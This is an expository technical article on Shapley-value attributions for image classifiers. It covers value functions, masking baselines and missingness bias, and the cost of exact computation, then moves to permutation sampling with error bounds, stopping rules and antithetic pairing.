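# Estimating pixel-wise Shapley values for image classifiers: sampling and DeepSHAP

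## Shapley values for the pixels of one image

An image classifier is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class it can assign. A pixel-wise attribution divides one of those scores among the pixels of one image. Each pixel gets a number for how much it raised or lowered the score, and the numbers plotted over the image make a heatmap. The Shapley value is one rule for dividing the score. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share a team's earnings among its members, and researchers have applied it to the inputs of predictive models since the early 2000s. If we start from a fully masked image and reveal the pixels one at a time, each pixel's credit is the change in the score when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of revealing the pixels.

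Nobody can compute that average exactly for images of ordinary size, so practitioners estimate it. They either run the classifier on many partly masked images or use DeepSHAP, a faster method that passes scores backwards through the network. To judge an estimate, one has to know which quantity it approximates, and that quantity depends on choices that the short version of the rule leaves open.

### Pixels as players

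Shapley's theory concerns a set N of n players. Any subset S is a coalition, and a value function v assigns it a number v(S), the amount its members would earn without the others. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) sets out the usual version for images. The players are the pixels of one fixed image. For a coalition S, the pixels in S keep their true values, a fixed fill replaces all the others, and v(S) is the classifier's logit for one target class on the resulting image. (A logit is a class score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.) The target class stays the same for every coalition, even when the classifier would label the masked image differently. The value v(S) may be negative.

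Adding pixel i to a coalition S changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the marginal contribution of i to S. The Shapley value of pixel i is its average marginal contribution over all n! orderings of the pixels, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, write as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl(v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\Bigr)$$

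where π runs over the orderings and P is the set of pixels that come before i in π. Many papers print a weighted sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Bigr)$$

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) presents the two formulas together, and counting orderings shows why they agree. The marginal contribution of i depends only on which pixels come before it, not on their order. For a coalition S that does not contain i, the members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the pixels after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so exactly |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! orderings have S, and only S, before i. These orderings all give the same marginal contribution, so grouping them into one term for each S and dividing by n! turns the first formula into the second.

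The weights of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1/n, whatever the size. The images with three visible pixels therefore count, as a group, exactly as much as the images with three missing pixels. About half of the total weight in a pixel's Shapley value goes to images with most of their pixels missing.

### A two-pixel example

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which describes the backward-pass method DeepLIFT, uses a small function that makes a good test case, f = min(i1, i2). Suppose the image has two pixels, i1 = 5 and i2 = 3, and masking a pixel sets it to 0. The four coalitions have the following scores.

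| Visible pixels | Input to f | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first only | (5, 0) | 0 |
| second only | (0, 3) | 0 |
| both | (5, 3) | 3 |

There are two orderings. In each, the pixel that appears first adds 0 and the other then adds 3. Each pixel appears first in one ordering, so its average is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The coalition formula gives the same answer, because with two players both weights are 1/2.

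Near (5, 3), a small change in the first pixel doesn't change the minimum, so its gradient is zero and only the second pixel appears to matter. The Shapley value still gives the first pixel half the credit, because without it the output would have been 0.

### Four axioms and one solution

The usual argument for this rule over others is that it alone satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the pixels' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the full image minus the score of the fully masked one.
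- Symmetry: two pixels that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal values.
- Null player: a pixel whose marginal contribution is always zero receives zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each pixel's value is the sum of its values under those two.

Textbook games set v(∅) to 0, so the Shapley values add up to v(N). A fully masked image still has a score, so for images the values add up to v(N) − v(∅). Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions along any one ordering are successive steps from v(∅) to v(N), which add up to this difference. Averaging over orderings keeps the sum the same.

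By Shapley's theorem, as Rozemberczki and colleagues state it, a single-valued solution satisfies all four conditions if and only if it is the Shapley value. This proof sketch follows *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024). A "unanimity game" pays 1 to any coalition that contains all of a given group T and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside T never change the payout, so they must get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so by linearity the axioms determine the shares in every game.

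The same decomposition gives a second way to interpret the Shapley value. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, treat the weight on each group T as the effect of a pattern that needs all its parts. Their example is a bird's head, which raises the score only when the forehead, eyes and beak are all visible. The Shapley value splits each effect equally among the members of the group. In the two-pixel example, only the pair has an effect, with a weight of 3, so each pixel gets 1.5.

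In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought a different set of three conditions to machine learning. They considered every explanation that consists of a constant plus one number for each feature present, a class that includes DeepLIFT and several other methods. Local accuracy requires the constant and the numbers to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires features absent from the original input to receive zero. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution is at least as large too. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. Lundberg and Lee proved this using a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, and concluded that any method in the class that departs from Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

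The uniqueness theorem applies only once the value function is fixed, and it does not help in choosing that function, which is the rule that turns a coalition into a masked image and a score. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, identified several incompatible choices in use and wrote that the differences between them render the uniqueness result "meaningless". The two-pixel example supports their point. If the input stays at (5, 3) but a masked pixel takes the value 4, the four scores become 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the Shapley values change from 1.5 and 1.5 to 0 and −1. Both answers are exact and satisfy every axiom. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also argues that some of the axioms themselves suit image data badly.

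### Which score to explain

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods in one framework based on three choices: how features are removed, which model output is explained, and how each feature's influence is summarised. The Shapley formula determines only the third, so the other two still have to be chosen.

Most work on classifiers uses the logit as the output to be explained, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) adopt it as the standard for problems with several classes in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Others use the predicted probability p, or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Shrikumar and colleagues argue against using probabilities. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2 and both inputs are 0 in the reference state, so the probability starts at 0.5. With inputs of 50 and 0, the probability is very close to 1, and the first input gets the whole gain of 0.5. With inputs of 100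 and 100, the probability is still close to 1, but each input gets 0.25. The first input's share halves even though its value doubles, because a probability cannot go above 1.

When the explained output is a logit, a pixel that raises every class's logit by the same amount can get a large attribution even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting each pixel's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the class being explained.

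### What replaces a masked pixel

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so masked pixels must be filled in. The simplest method takes the missing values from a single reference image, which much of the literature calls a baseline. The reference may be all black, uniform grey, the average of the training images or a blurred copy of the image itself. This method needs only one forward pass of the classifier per coalition. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that, for tabular data, using a single reference likewise saves computation but makes the results depend heavily on the reference chosen.

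With a black reference, masking a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so that pixel is a null player and its Shapley value is exactly zero. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black, the empty background can therefore never receive credit, even where its emptiness distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Shrikumar and colleagues still chose black for MNIST because it is the natural background of those images.

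Ren and colleagues tried to measure how well different fills remove information. They divided 20 MNIST digits and 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, into 8 by 8 grids and masked cells at random. They added up the strengths of all the joint patterns in the masked image, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided the result by the total for the intact image. A lower ratio is better because a good fill removes old patterns and adds no new ones.

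| Masked cells become | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| black | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| the dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| a blurred copy | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| values conditional on the visible cells | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| a reference learned for the purpose | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Black did worst on MNIST, even though it looks most natural there, and the mean did well on digits but worst on photographs. The learned reference did best on both, partly because Ren and colleagues trained it to suppress the kind of surplus patterns that the ratio measures. They also tested the fills on an MNIST decision tree whose true Shapley values they could compute. About 93% of the values were correct with black, the mean or a background set, and 97% with the learned reference. The effect of the fill evidently depends a good deal on the model.

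A background set of images can replace the single reference. For each coalition S, every background image in turn supplies the missing pixels, and v(S) is the average score. The most ambitious option draws the missing pixels from their distribution given the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee defined their SHAP values this way, with v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, and derived the simpler options as approximations. If the features are independent, the visible pixels carry no information about the hidden ones, and a background set gives the right answer. If the model is also linear, the average over the background set equals the score with the average image as the reference. Neither condition holds for a deep network applied to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent and the network is not linear.

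### Masked images are unlike the training data

Whatever values replace the missing pixels, most coalitions produce images that don't look like real photographs. A classifier's outputs on such images may not be meaningful, yet Shapley values are computed entirely from differences between these outputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Suppose a classifier tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". The explanation for a photograph of a dog will then partly describe how the classifier reacts to black pixels.

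Something similar happens in real networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and classified them with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image blacked out, most were unrelated to its content. Jain and colleagues then tried eight fill colours with LIME, a related explanation method that also switches regions off and on. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than random rankings would. They did not test Shapley values, but these are computed from the same kind of masked image, and half their weight falls on images with more than half the pixels missing.

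Some remedies change the network or its output. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, and Jain and colleagues largely removed the problem by dropping the masked patches from the input. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) gets a similar result by masking the transformer's attention, and notes that most earlier Shapley studies used convolutional networks and replaced masked pixels with a fixed value. Neither technique can hide a single pixel inside a patch. For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues found that retraining with half the patches removed at random helps a great deal, but the explanation then applies to the retrained network rather than the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear correction to the logits is enough to reduce the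 bias and takes far less computation than retraining.

The other replies change the value function. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version, which evaluates the model only on inputs that could occur. The manifold is the thin region of input space where real data lie, and splicing one digit's pixels into another almost always produces an input outside it. To show the harm this does, they built artificial data with 20 features, in which an outlier is a point whose first five features disagree with the rest. A correct explanation must rank those five highest. Values computed by splicing failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional values failed far less often.

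Nobody knows the true conditional distribution for images, so Frye and colleagues tried two ways of learning it. In one, a generative model fills in the missing pixels, and in the other, a surrogate network learns to predict the original classifier's output directly from masked images. On MNIST, the mean squared error between the classifier's output on the full digit and the value assigned to a coalition was 0.045 for splicing, 0.026 for the generative model and 0.012 for the surrogate. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative model. The resulting heatmaps followed the pen strokes more closely. The conditional expectation minimises this error by definition, so the results show which method comes closest to it, but not whether it is the right value to use.

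Sundararajan and Najmi think it is not. They take the function f = y², which ignores its other input x, and data in which x and y are both 5 in one rare case and small otherwise. Either input alone identifies the rare case, so the conditional Shapley values divide the gain of 22.5 equally, and x gets 11.25 even though the function never uses it. The null player axiom still holds for v but not for the model. Frye and colleagues regard the same behaviour as a merit. They retrained a network that predicts income so that it stopped responding directly to a person's sex, while 98.5% of its predictions stayed the same. Under splicing, the Shapley value for sex fell to zero, although other features still carried the same information into the prediction. The conditional values barely changed. Sundararajan and Najmi want to know what the network computes, while Frye and colleagues want to know what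 information its output reflects. The first question seems more natural for someone debugging a classifier, but answering it by splicing takes the network outside its training data.

The conditional approach also takes a lot of compute. According to Yeh and colleagues, sampling takes 10 to 100 model runs for each coalition, compared with one for a fixed reference. They also proved that the surrogate's training objective is minimized by a plain average over the training examples that match the visible pixels. For photographs, a handful of pixels will usually match only one example, the image itself, so the first few pixels in any ordering get all the credit and the heatmap becomes flat. A real surrogate avoids this only to the extent that it fails to reach that minimum. As a compromise, Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that accounts for both the model's output and the probability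 of the masked input.

Modern image generators can fill large missing regions realistically, but single pixels are harder. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses a generator to replace whole segments of an image for LIME. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used patches of 16 by 16 pixels because its generator handled scattered pixels poorly, and found that the generator often added a new object when more than half the image was removed. Both problems affect pixel-wise Shapley sampling, because a random ordering of pixels produces scattered holes, and in half the cases more than half the image is missing.

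### The cost of an exact answer

Even with one fixed reference and one model run per coalition, there are too many coalitions to compute exact Shapley values. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ coalitions, and the exact formula needs the score of every one. The same scores can be reused for every pixel, but each added pixel doubles the number of scores needed.

Computing exact Shapley values for 18 features takes 262,144 model runs, one per coalition, or under five minutes at a thousand runs a second. Thirty features take about a billion runs, or twelve days. An MNIST digit, at 28 by 28, has 784 pixels and about 10²³⁶ coalitions. A photograph at 224 by 224, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, and the number of its coalitions has more than 15,000 digits. Using a background set of 100 images multiplies the number of runs by 100. Faster hardware will not make this many runs feasible,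 so for whole images at full resolution, every published Shapley heatmap of a deep network is an estimate. The simplest way to get one is to average over a random sample of the pixel orderings.

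## Estimating pixel values from random orderings

A pixel's Shapley value is an average over every ordering of the pixels, so permutation sampling estimates it from a random sample of orderings. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on any network.

### One walk through the image

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Put the pixels in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Run the classifier on the fully masked image and note the score.
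3. Reveal the first pixel in the order, run the classifier again, and credit that pixel with the change in the score.
4. Reveal the other pixels one at a time in the same way, until the whole image is visible.
5. Repeat this walk for m independent orderings and average each pixel's m credits.

Rozemberczki and colleagues give a three-player game that is small enough to check by hand. The players can represent the pixels of a three-pixel image that scores 0 when fully masked. Revealing the pixels in the order 3, 1, 2 raises the score from 0 to 14, then 21, then 25, so the third pixel gets 14, the first 7 and the second 4. Revealing them in the order 2, 3, 1 raises it from 0 to 11, then 23, then 25.

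| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| Order 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| Average of the two walks | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 | 25 |
| Exact Shapley values | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 | 25 |

All three estimates are inaccurate, but they add up to exactly the right total because the credits in each walk do. Even a heatmap from a single walk would have the correct sum, so the sum is no evidence of accuracy.

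One walk gives an estimate for every pixel. The score after one pixel appears is also the score before the next one does, and Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, note that reusing it halves the number of model runs. An image with n pixels needs n + 1 scores per walk. Two of these, for the fully masked image and the full image, are the same in every walk, so each further ordering needs n − 1 new model runs, or about one per pixel. Because the ordering fixes all the masked images in advance, a graphics processor can handle them in large batches.

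The alternative is to estimate one pixel at a time, with new orderings for each. Chen, Covert and colleagues compare the two approaches in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Working pixel by pixel takes two model runs per credit, and the estimates are no longer guaranteed to add up to the total, but it allows more runs for the pixels that need them.

### From the Electoral College to image classifiers

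The method dates from 1960, when Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley's RAND memorandum *Values of Large Games, IV* treated the US Electoral College as a game whose players are the states. A coalition of states is worth 1 if its electoral votes win the election and 0 if they don't. In any ordering, the state whose votes complete the majority gets all the credit, so a state's Shapley value is the fraction of orderings in which it completes the majority. Fifty players form about 10¹⁵ coalitions, so Mann and Shapley sampled orderings instead of listing coalitions. In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) calculated the values exactly for 51 players, and the results agreed with their earlier conclusion that the system favours the larger states.

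Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada analysed the method for cooperative games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). "Polynomial" refers to the number of scores the method needs, which grows in proportion to the number of orderings times the number of players, whereas the exact formula needs 2ⁿ scores for n players.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used sampling to estimate Shapley values for a classifier's features. Earlier general-purpose methods changed one feature at a time, which fails even on "1 OR 1". Changing either input alone leaves the answer at 1, so neither input gets any credit. Shapley values avoid this problem, but they average over feature orderings, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's value function also averaged over every possible setting of the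 hidden features. They sampled both averages together. For each sample of a feature's credit, they drew a random ordering and a random instance to supply the hidden features' values, then took the difference between two predictions.

A sampler can also avoid most of the extra computation that a background set requires by drawing one background image per ordering and keeping it for the whole walk, instead of scoring each coalition against every background image. On average, the estimates still equal the Shapley values for the full background set, but they need more orderings to reach a given accuracy. The credits in each walk add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the background image drawn for that walk, so their total is correct only on average.

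On data sets with four to eight features, Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error. Their largest data set had 279 features, and explaining one prediction could take more than an hour on a laptop. They concluded that the method was less suitable for models with several hundred features or more. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) describes a later version that takes more samples for the features whose contributions vary most. It reports real-time explanations for a few dozen features, far fewer than the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

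In *Shap-CAM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied permutation sampling to photographs, but the players were positions in the feature map of a network's last convolutional layer instead of pixels. They masked these positions, used 10,000 samples by default and enlarged the result to the size of the photograph. The feature map is a far coarser grid than the image, which makes it practical to sample many orderings, but the resulting values belong to its positions and not to the input pixels.

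### How the error shrinks

Permutation sampling is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Each ordering has probability 1/n!, so a pixel's expected credit from one walk is the sum of its marginal contributions over all orderings, divided by n!, which is the definition of its Shapley value. This holds for any m, even m = 1, but only for the value function that the walks use. If a black fill pushes the classifier towards "crossword puzzle", sampling more orderings will measure that effect more precisely but won't remove it.

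To find the size of a typical error, let σ be the standard deviation of a pixel's marginal contribution across orderings. Variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of m credits has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m divides the variance by m², which leaves σ²/m. The square root of this is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many model runs, and one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many. Antithetic sampling, stratified sampling and KernelSHAP are all designed to reduce the error for the same number of runs.

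In the example f = min(i1, i2) at (5, 3), each walk credits the two pixels with either (0, 3) or (3, 0), with equal probability. Both possible credits are 1.5 away from the true value of 1.5, so σ = 1.5. The standard error is 0.15 with 100 orderings and 0.075 with 400. If the first pixel comes first in 57 of 100 orderings, it receives 3 in the other 43, so its estimate is 1.29 and the second pixel's is 1.71. The two errors are equal and opposite because the credits always sum to 3.

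### The price of a guarantee

Nobody knows σ before the sampling starts. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) gets around this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality needs only r, the width of the range that contains all the marginal contributions:

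$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure that we are willing to accept, and solve for m, we get the number of orderings:

$$m=\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

When the explained output is a probability, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the formula gives 20,000 × ln 40, or about 74,000 orderings. A logit has no fixed range, so this guarantee applies to logits only if one can first bound how much they change.

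The 74,000 orderings are enough for only one pixel, chosen in advance. At a 5% risk for each of the 784 pixels, we could expect as many as 39 to miss the target. To limit the risk of any miss to 5%, we divide that 5% equally among the pixels, which replaces ln 40 with ln(40 × 784) and raises the number of orderings to about 207,000. Each ordering needs 783 new model runs, so the total is about 162 million runs, or 45 hours at a thousand runs a second. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) derives the same pattern for climate simulations, where the number of orderings grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, but the computation per ordering grows in proportion to the number of players.

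Published work doesn't always sample enough orderings for its own bounds to be informative. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) presents a method that divides credit among the channels at each position of a spatial grid. It proves a bound that tightens with the number of orderings, but its experiments use at most ten per grid cell. For contributions between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with ten orderings guarantees only an error below 0.86 at 95% confidence, which rules out very little.

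### Worst cases and likely cases

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every function with the given range, including functions that behave like no useful image classifier. One example is a classifier whose score flips between 0 and 1 each time another pixel appears. A pixel adds 1 if it comes at an odd position in the ordering and subtracts 1 if it comes at an even position, so its Shapley value is zero and its σ is 1, the largest possible.

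A second artificial classifier is closer to the Electoral College. Its score stays at 0 until half of the 784 pixels are visible, whichever half that is, and then jumps to 1. Each walk credits one pixel with 1 and all the others with 0. By symmetry every pixel has a Shapley value of 1/784, about 0.0013, and the variance of its credits is also about 0.0013. The number of orderings needed for an error below 0.01 at one pixel, with 95% confidence, now depends heavily on the method of calculation:

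| Calculation | Score flips at every pixel (σ² = 1) | Score jumps once (σ² ≈ 0.0013) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, range −1 to 1 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| Chebyshev, variance known | 200,000 | 255 |
| Normal approximation, variance known | 38,000 | 49 |

Chebyshev's inequality holds for any sample size but requires the variance. The confidence interval of Castro, Gómez and Tejada uses the normal approximation from the central limit theorem. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) points out that this interval is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity and gives no guarantee for a finite sample. With 49 orderings and a contribution that occurs once in 784, there is little reason to trust it. But 74,000 and 255 both come from valid guarantees, and they differ only because one guarantee takes the variance into account.

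Measurements on tabular data are much closer to the last column. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko assumed the worst-case variance of 1 and calculated that they would need about 65,000 samples per feature for an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence. They then measured the variances on 23 data sets with 4 to 279 features, and the largest for any single feature was 0.44. For the model that was hardest to explain on each data set, the variances of all the features added up to between 0.14 and 1.62, and this total did not tend to rise with the number of features. On the data set with 279 features, the average variance was 0.001.

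If each newly revealed feature can only raise a score that runs from 0 to 1, the credits in a walk are all positive and add up to at most 1. Their squares then also add up to at most 1, so the total variance is at most 1 however many features there are. This limit may not hold for image classifiers, because revealing a pixel often lowers the score, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested no images. Still, a typical pixel's variance is probably far below the worst case.

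However, an error of 0.01 is a poor target. If revealing a whole digit raises the probability from about 0 to about 1, the average pixel's share is 1/784, and 0.01 is about eight times that. For the classifier that jumps once, a heatmap of all zeros would meet the target at every pixel without any model runs. A standard error of a tenth of the average share is a more sensible target. Reaching it takes about 78,000 orderings and 61 million model runs, so the extra precision cancels most of the reduction in model runs that we got by replacing the worst-case variance with a realistic one.

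A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as a digit, so one ordering takes about 50,000 model runs, or 50 seconds at a thousand runs a second. A hundred orderings take 84 minutes. The number of orderings required by Hoeffding's inequality for all the pixels together rises only to 290,000, but these would take 14.6 billion runs, or more than five months. The average share also drops to 0.00002, so even this guarantee would allow errors 500 times the size of a typical value. A common alternative is to divide the credit among patches instead of pixels.

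### When to stop

Most stopping rules use an estimate of σ computed during the sampling. For each pixel, the program keeps running totals of the credits and their squares. These totals give the standard deviation so far, and dividing it by √m estimates the standard error. The interval within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate contains the true value about 95% of the time. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* plots running estimates with such intervals for carbon dioxide and methane, next to exact values. The exact values could be computed because the model has only 14 factors, so 16,384 runs cover every coalition.

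Comparing repeated estimates also measures the uncertainty, and makes it easier to see. Suppose we divide 1,000 walks into 20 batches of 50 and draw a heatmap from each batch. Where the 20 heatmaps differ, the values are still uncertain. The standard deviation of a pixel's 20 batch estimates, divided by √20, estimates the standard error of its overall average. The method also works for estimators that do not simply average independent credits.

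A small standard error can be misleading early on. After 100 walks with the classifier that jumps once, about 94 pixels have received any credit, and their estimates are 0.01 or more. The other 690 have received only zeros, so their estimates and estimated standard errors are zero. A rule that checks each pixel separately would count these 690 as finished, although all their estimates are wrong, and the heatmap would show scattered dots when the true values are all equal. Checking the largest standard error in the image avoids this mistake, because the estimates for the 94 pixels are still clearly uncertain.

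*shapr* (2025) describes a software package of the same name that uses a rule of this kind. The package scores a set of coalitions, resamples them to estimate the standard deviation of each Shapley value, and adds more coalitions if the standard deviations are too large. The rule comes from Ian Covert and Su-In Lee, who divide the largest standard deviation by the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values and suggest stopping when the ratio falls below 0.01. If the Shapley values in a heatmap run from −0.01 to 0.02, the largest standard deviation must fall below 0.0003. Because the threshold adapts to the scale of the values, it suits pixels much better than a fixed error of 0.01.

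In their 2013 running-time tests, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a stricter rule, taking enough samples that the error had only a 5% chance of exceeding 1% of the contribution itself. This works for features that clearly matter, but it would be impractical for a heatmap, where many pixels have values close to zero. A pixel whose positive and negative contributions cancel exactly would never satisfy the rule.

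Other researchers stop sampling when the estimates no longer move. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which attributes networks' predictions to database columns, tracks the change in the estimates between checkpoints and stops once the curve flattens. But a running average changes less as sampling continues simply because each new ordering has less weight, so a flat curve doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If b new orderings join an average of m, and b is much smaller than m, the typical change is about σ√b/m, while the typical error is σ/√m. In the min example, going from 10,000 to 10,100 orderings moves an estimate by about 0.0015, but its standard error is still 0.015, ten times as large.

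### Stable rankings and accurate values

Many uses of a heatmap depend only on which pixels rank highest. Two pixels are likely to be in the right order when the gap between their true values is well above the standard error of the estimated difference. The two pixels' standard errors are not enough to calculate this, because credits from the same walk are not independent. In the min example, the difference between the two credits is 3 or −3 in every walk, so the standard error of the estimated difference is 3/√m, twice that of either pixel.

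The number of orderings needed to rank two pixels grows with the inverse square of the gap between their values. If the difference between the two pixels' credits has a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes about 100 orderings to separate values that are 0.01 apart with 95% confidence, and about a million to separate values 0.0001 apart. A few dominant pixels can therefore settle at the top of the ranking while their estimates are still rough. Among hundreds of weak pixels, the order may keep changing long after the estimates are accurate enough for any practical purpose. The two pixels in the min example are the extreme case, since both have a Shapley value of exactly 1.5. More orderings bring both estimates closer to 1.5, but which one ranks higher remains a matter of chance.

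This complicates comparisons between methods. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* found that permutation sampling and KernelSHAP ranked some columns differently, and argued from flattening curves that too few samples was not the cause. With the same value function, both methods converge to the same Shapley values, so a lasting disagreement means either that the value functions differ or that at least one method needs more samples. Repeating each method independently would give stronger evidence than the curves. If two runs of the same method disagree as much as the two methods do, sampling error is large enough to explain the difference.

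We can use the same check to decide when to stop sampling. If only the 50 highest-ranked pixels matter, we can split the walks in half, rank the pixels separately in each half, and count how many appear in both top-50 lists. Each half has a standard error √2 times that of the full sample, so if the halves largely agree, the ranking from all the walks should be at least as reliable as the ranking from either half.

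## Getting more accuracy from the same number of model runs

The standard error of permutation sampling is σ/√m, so with a fixed number of orderings, the error can shrink only if the averaged credits vary less. Some methods do this by choosing orderings whose errors offset each other. Others score coalitions one at a time, without orderings, and recover the Shapley values by averaging or regression. Most of these methods come from work on tables with a few dozen columns, and how well they suit an image depends largely on how the computation they need grows with the number of players.

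### An ordering and its reverse

Antithetic sampling uses each random ordering of the pixels both forwards and backwards. A pixel that comes early in one ordering comes late in the other, so an unusually high credit in the first is often offset by an unusually low one in the second. The reverse of a random ordering is equally likely to be any of the n! orderings, so the estimate stays unbiased.

Let ρ be the correlation between a pixel's credit in an ordering and its credit in the reverse. The average of the two credits has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and averaging m/2 independent pairs, which takes m orderings in all, gives

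$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}\,(1+\rho_i)$$

If the correlation ρ between the two credits in a pair is zero, pairing doesn't change the variance of the estimate; if ρ is positive, pairing increases it. If ρ is −0.5, pairing halves the variance, as doubling the number of model runs would. Because the two credits in a pair are not independent, a program that estimates the standard error has to treat each pair's average as a single draw.

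In the example f = min(i1, i2) at (5, 3), one ordering credits the two pixels with (0, 3) and its reverse credits them with (3, 0). Their average, (1.5, 1.5), is exact because the pair covers every possible ordering of two pixels, whereas 400 independent orderings left a standard error of 0.075. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that averaging an ordering with its reverse is exact for any number of players, as long as the score is a sum of single-player effects and joint effects of two players. A joint effect of two pixels appears in the score when the second of them becomes visible. One ordering therefore credits the whole effect to one pixel and its reverse credits it to the other, so the average splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. For a digit with 784 pixels, the two orderings take 1,568 model runs.

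Pairing helps less when the joint effects involve more pixels. If k pixels raise the score only when all of them are visible, the last of them to appear gets the credit in each walk, and the first gets it in the reverse walk. A pixel's credits in the two walks therefore have a correlation of −1/(k − 1). The variance falls by half for k = 3, by 11% for k = 10 and by 1% for k = 100. An eye or a beak in a photograph can cover hundreds of pixels, so pairing probably reduces the variance less for single pixels than for large patches.

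Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. They split the value function into an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, the image with visible and masked pixels swapped. A pixel's contributions to the even part in an ordering and its reverse therefore cancel out. This means that the even part adds nothing to any Shapley value, and pairing each ordering with its reverse removes all the noise the even part causes.

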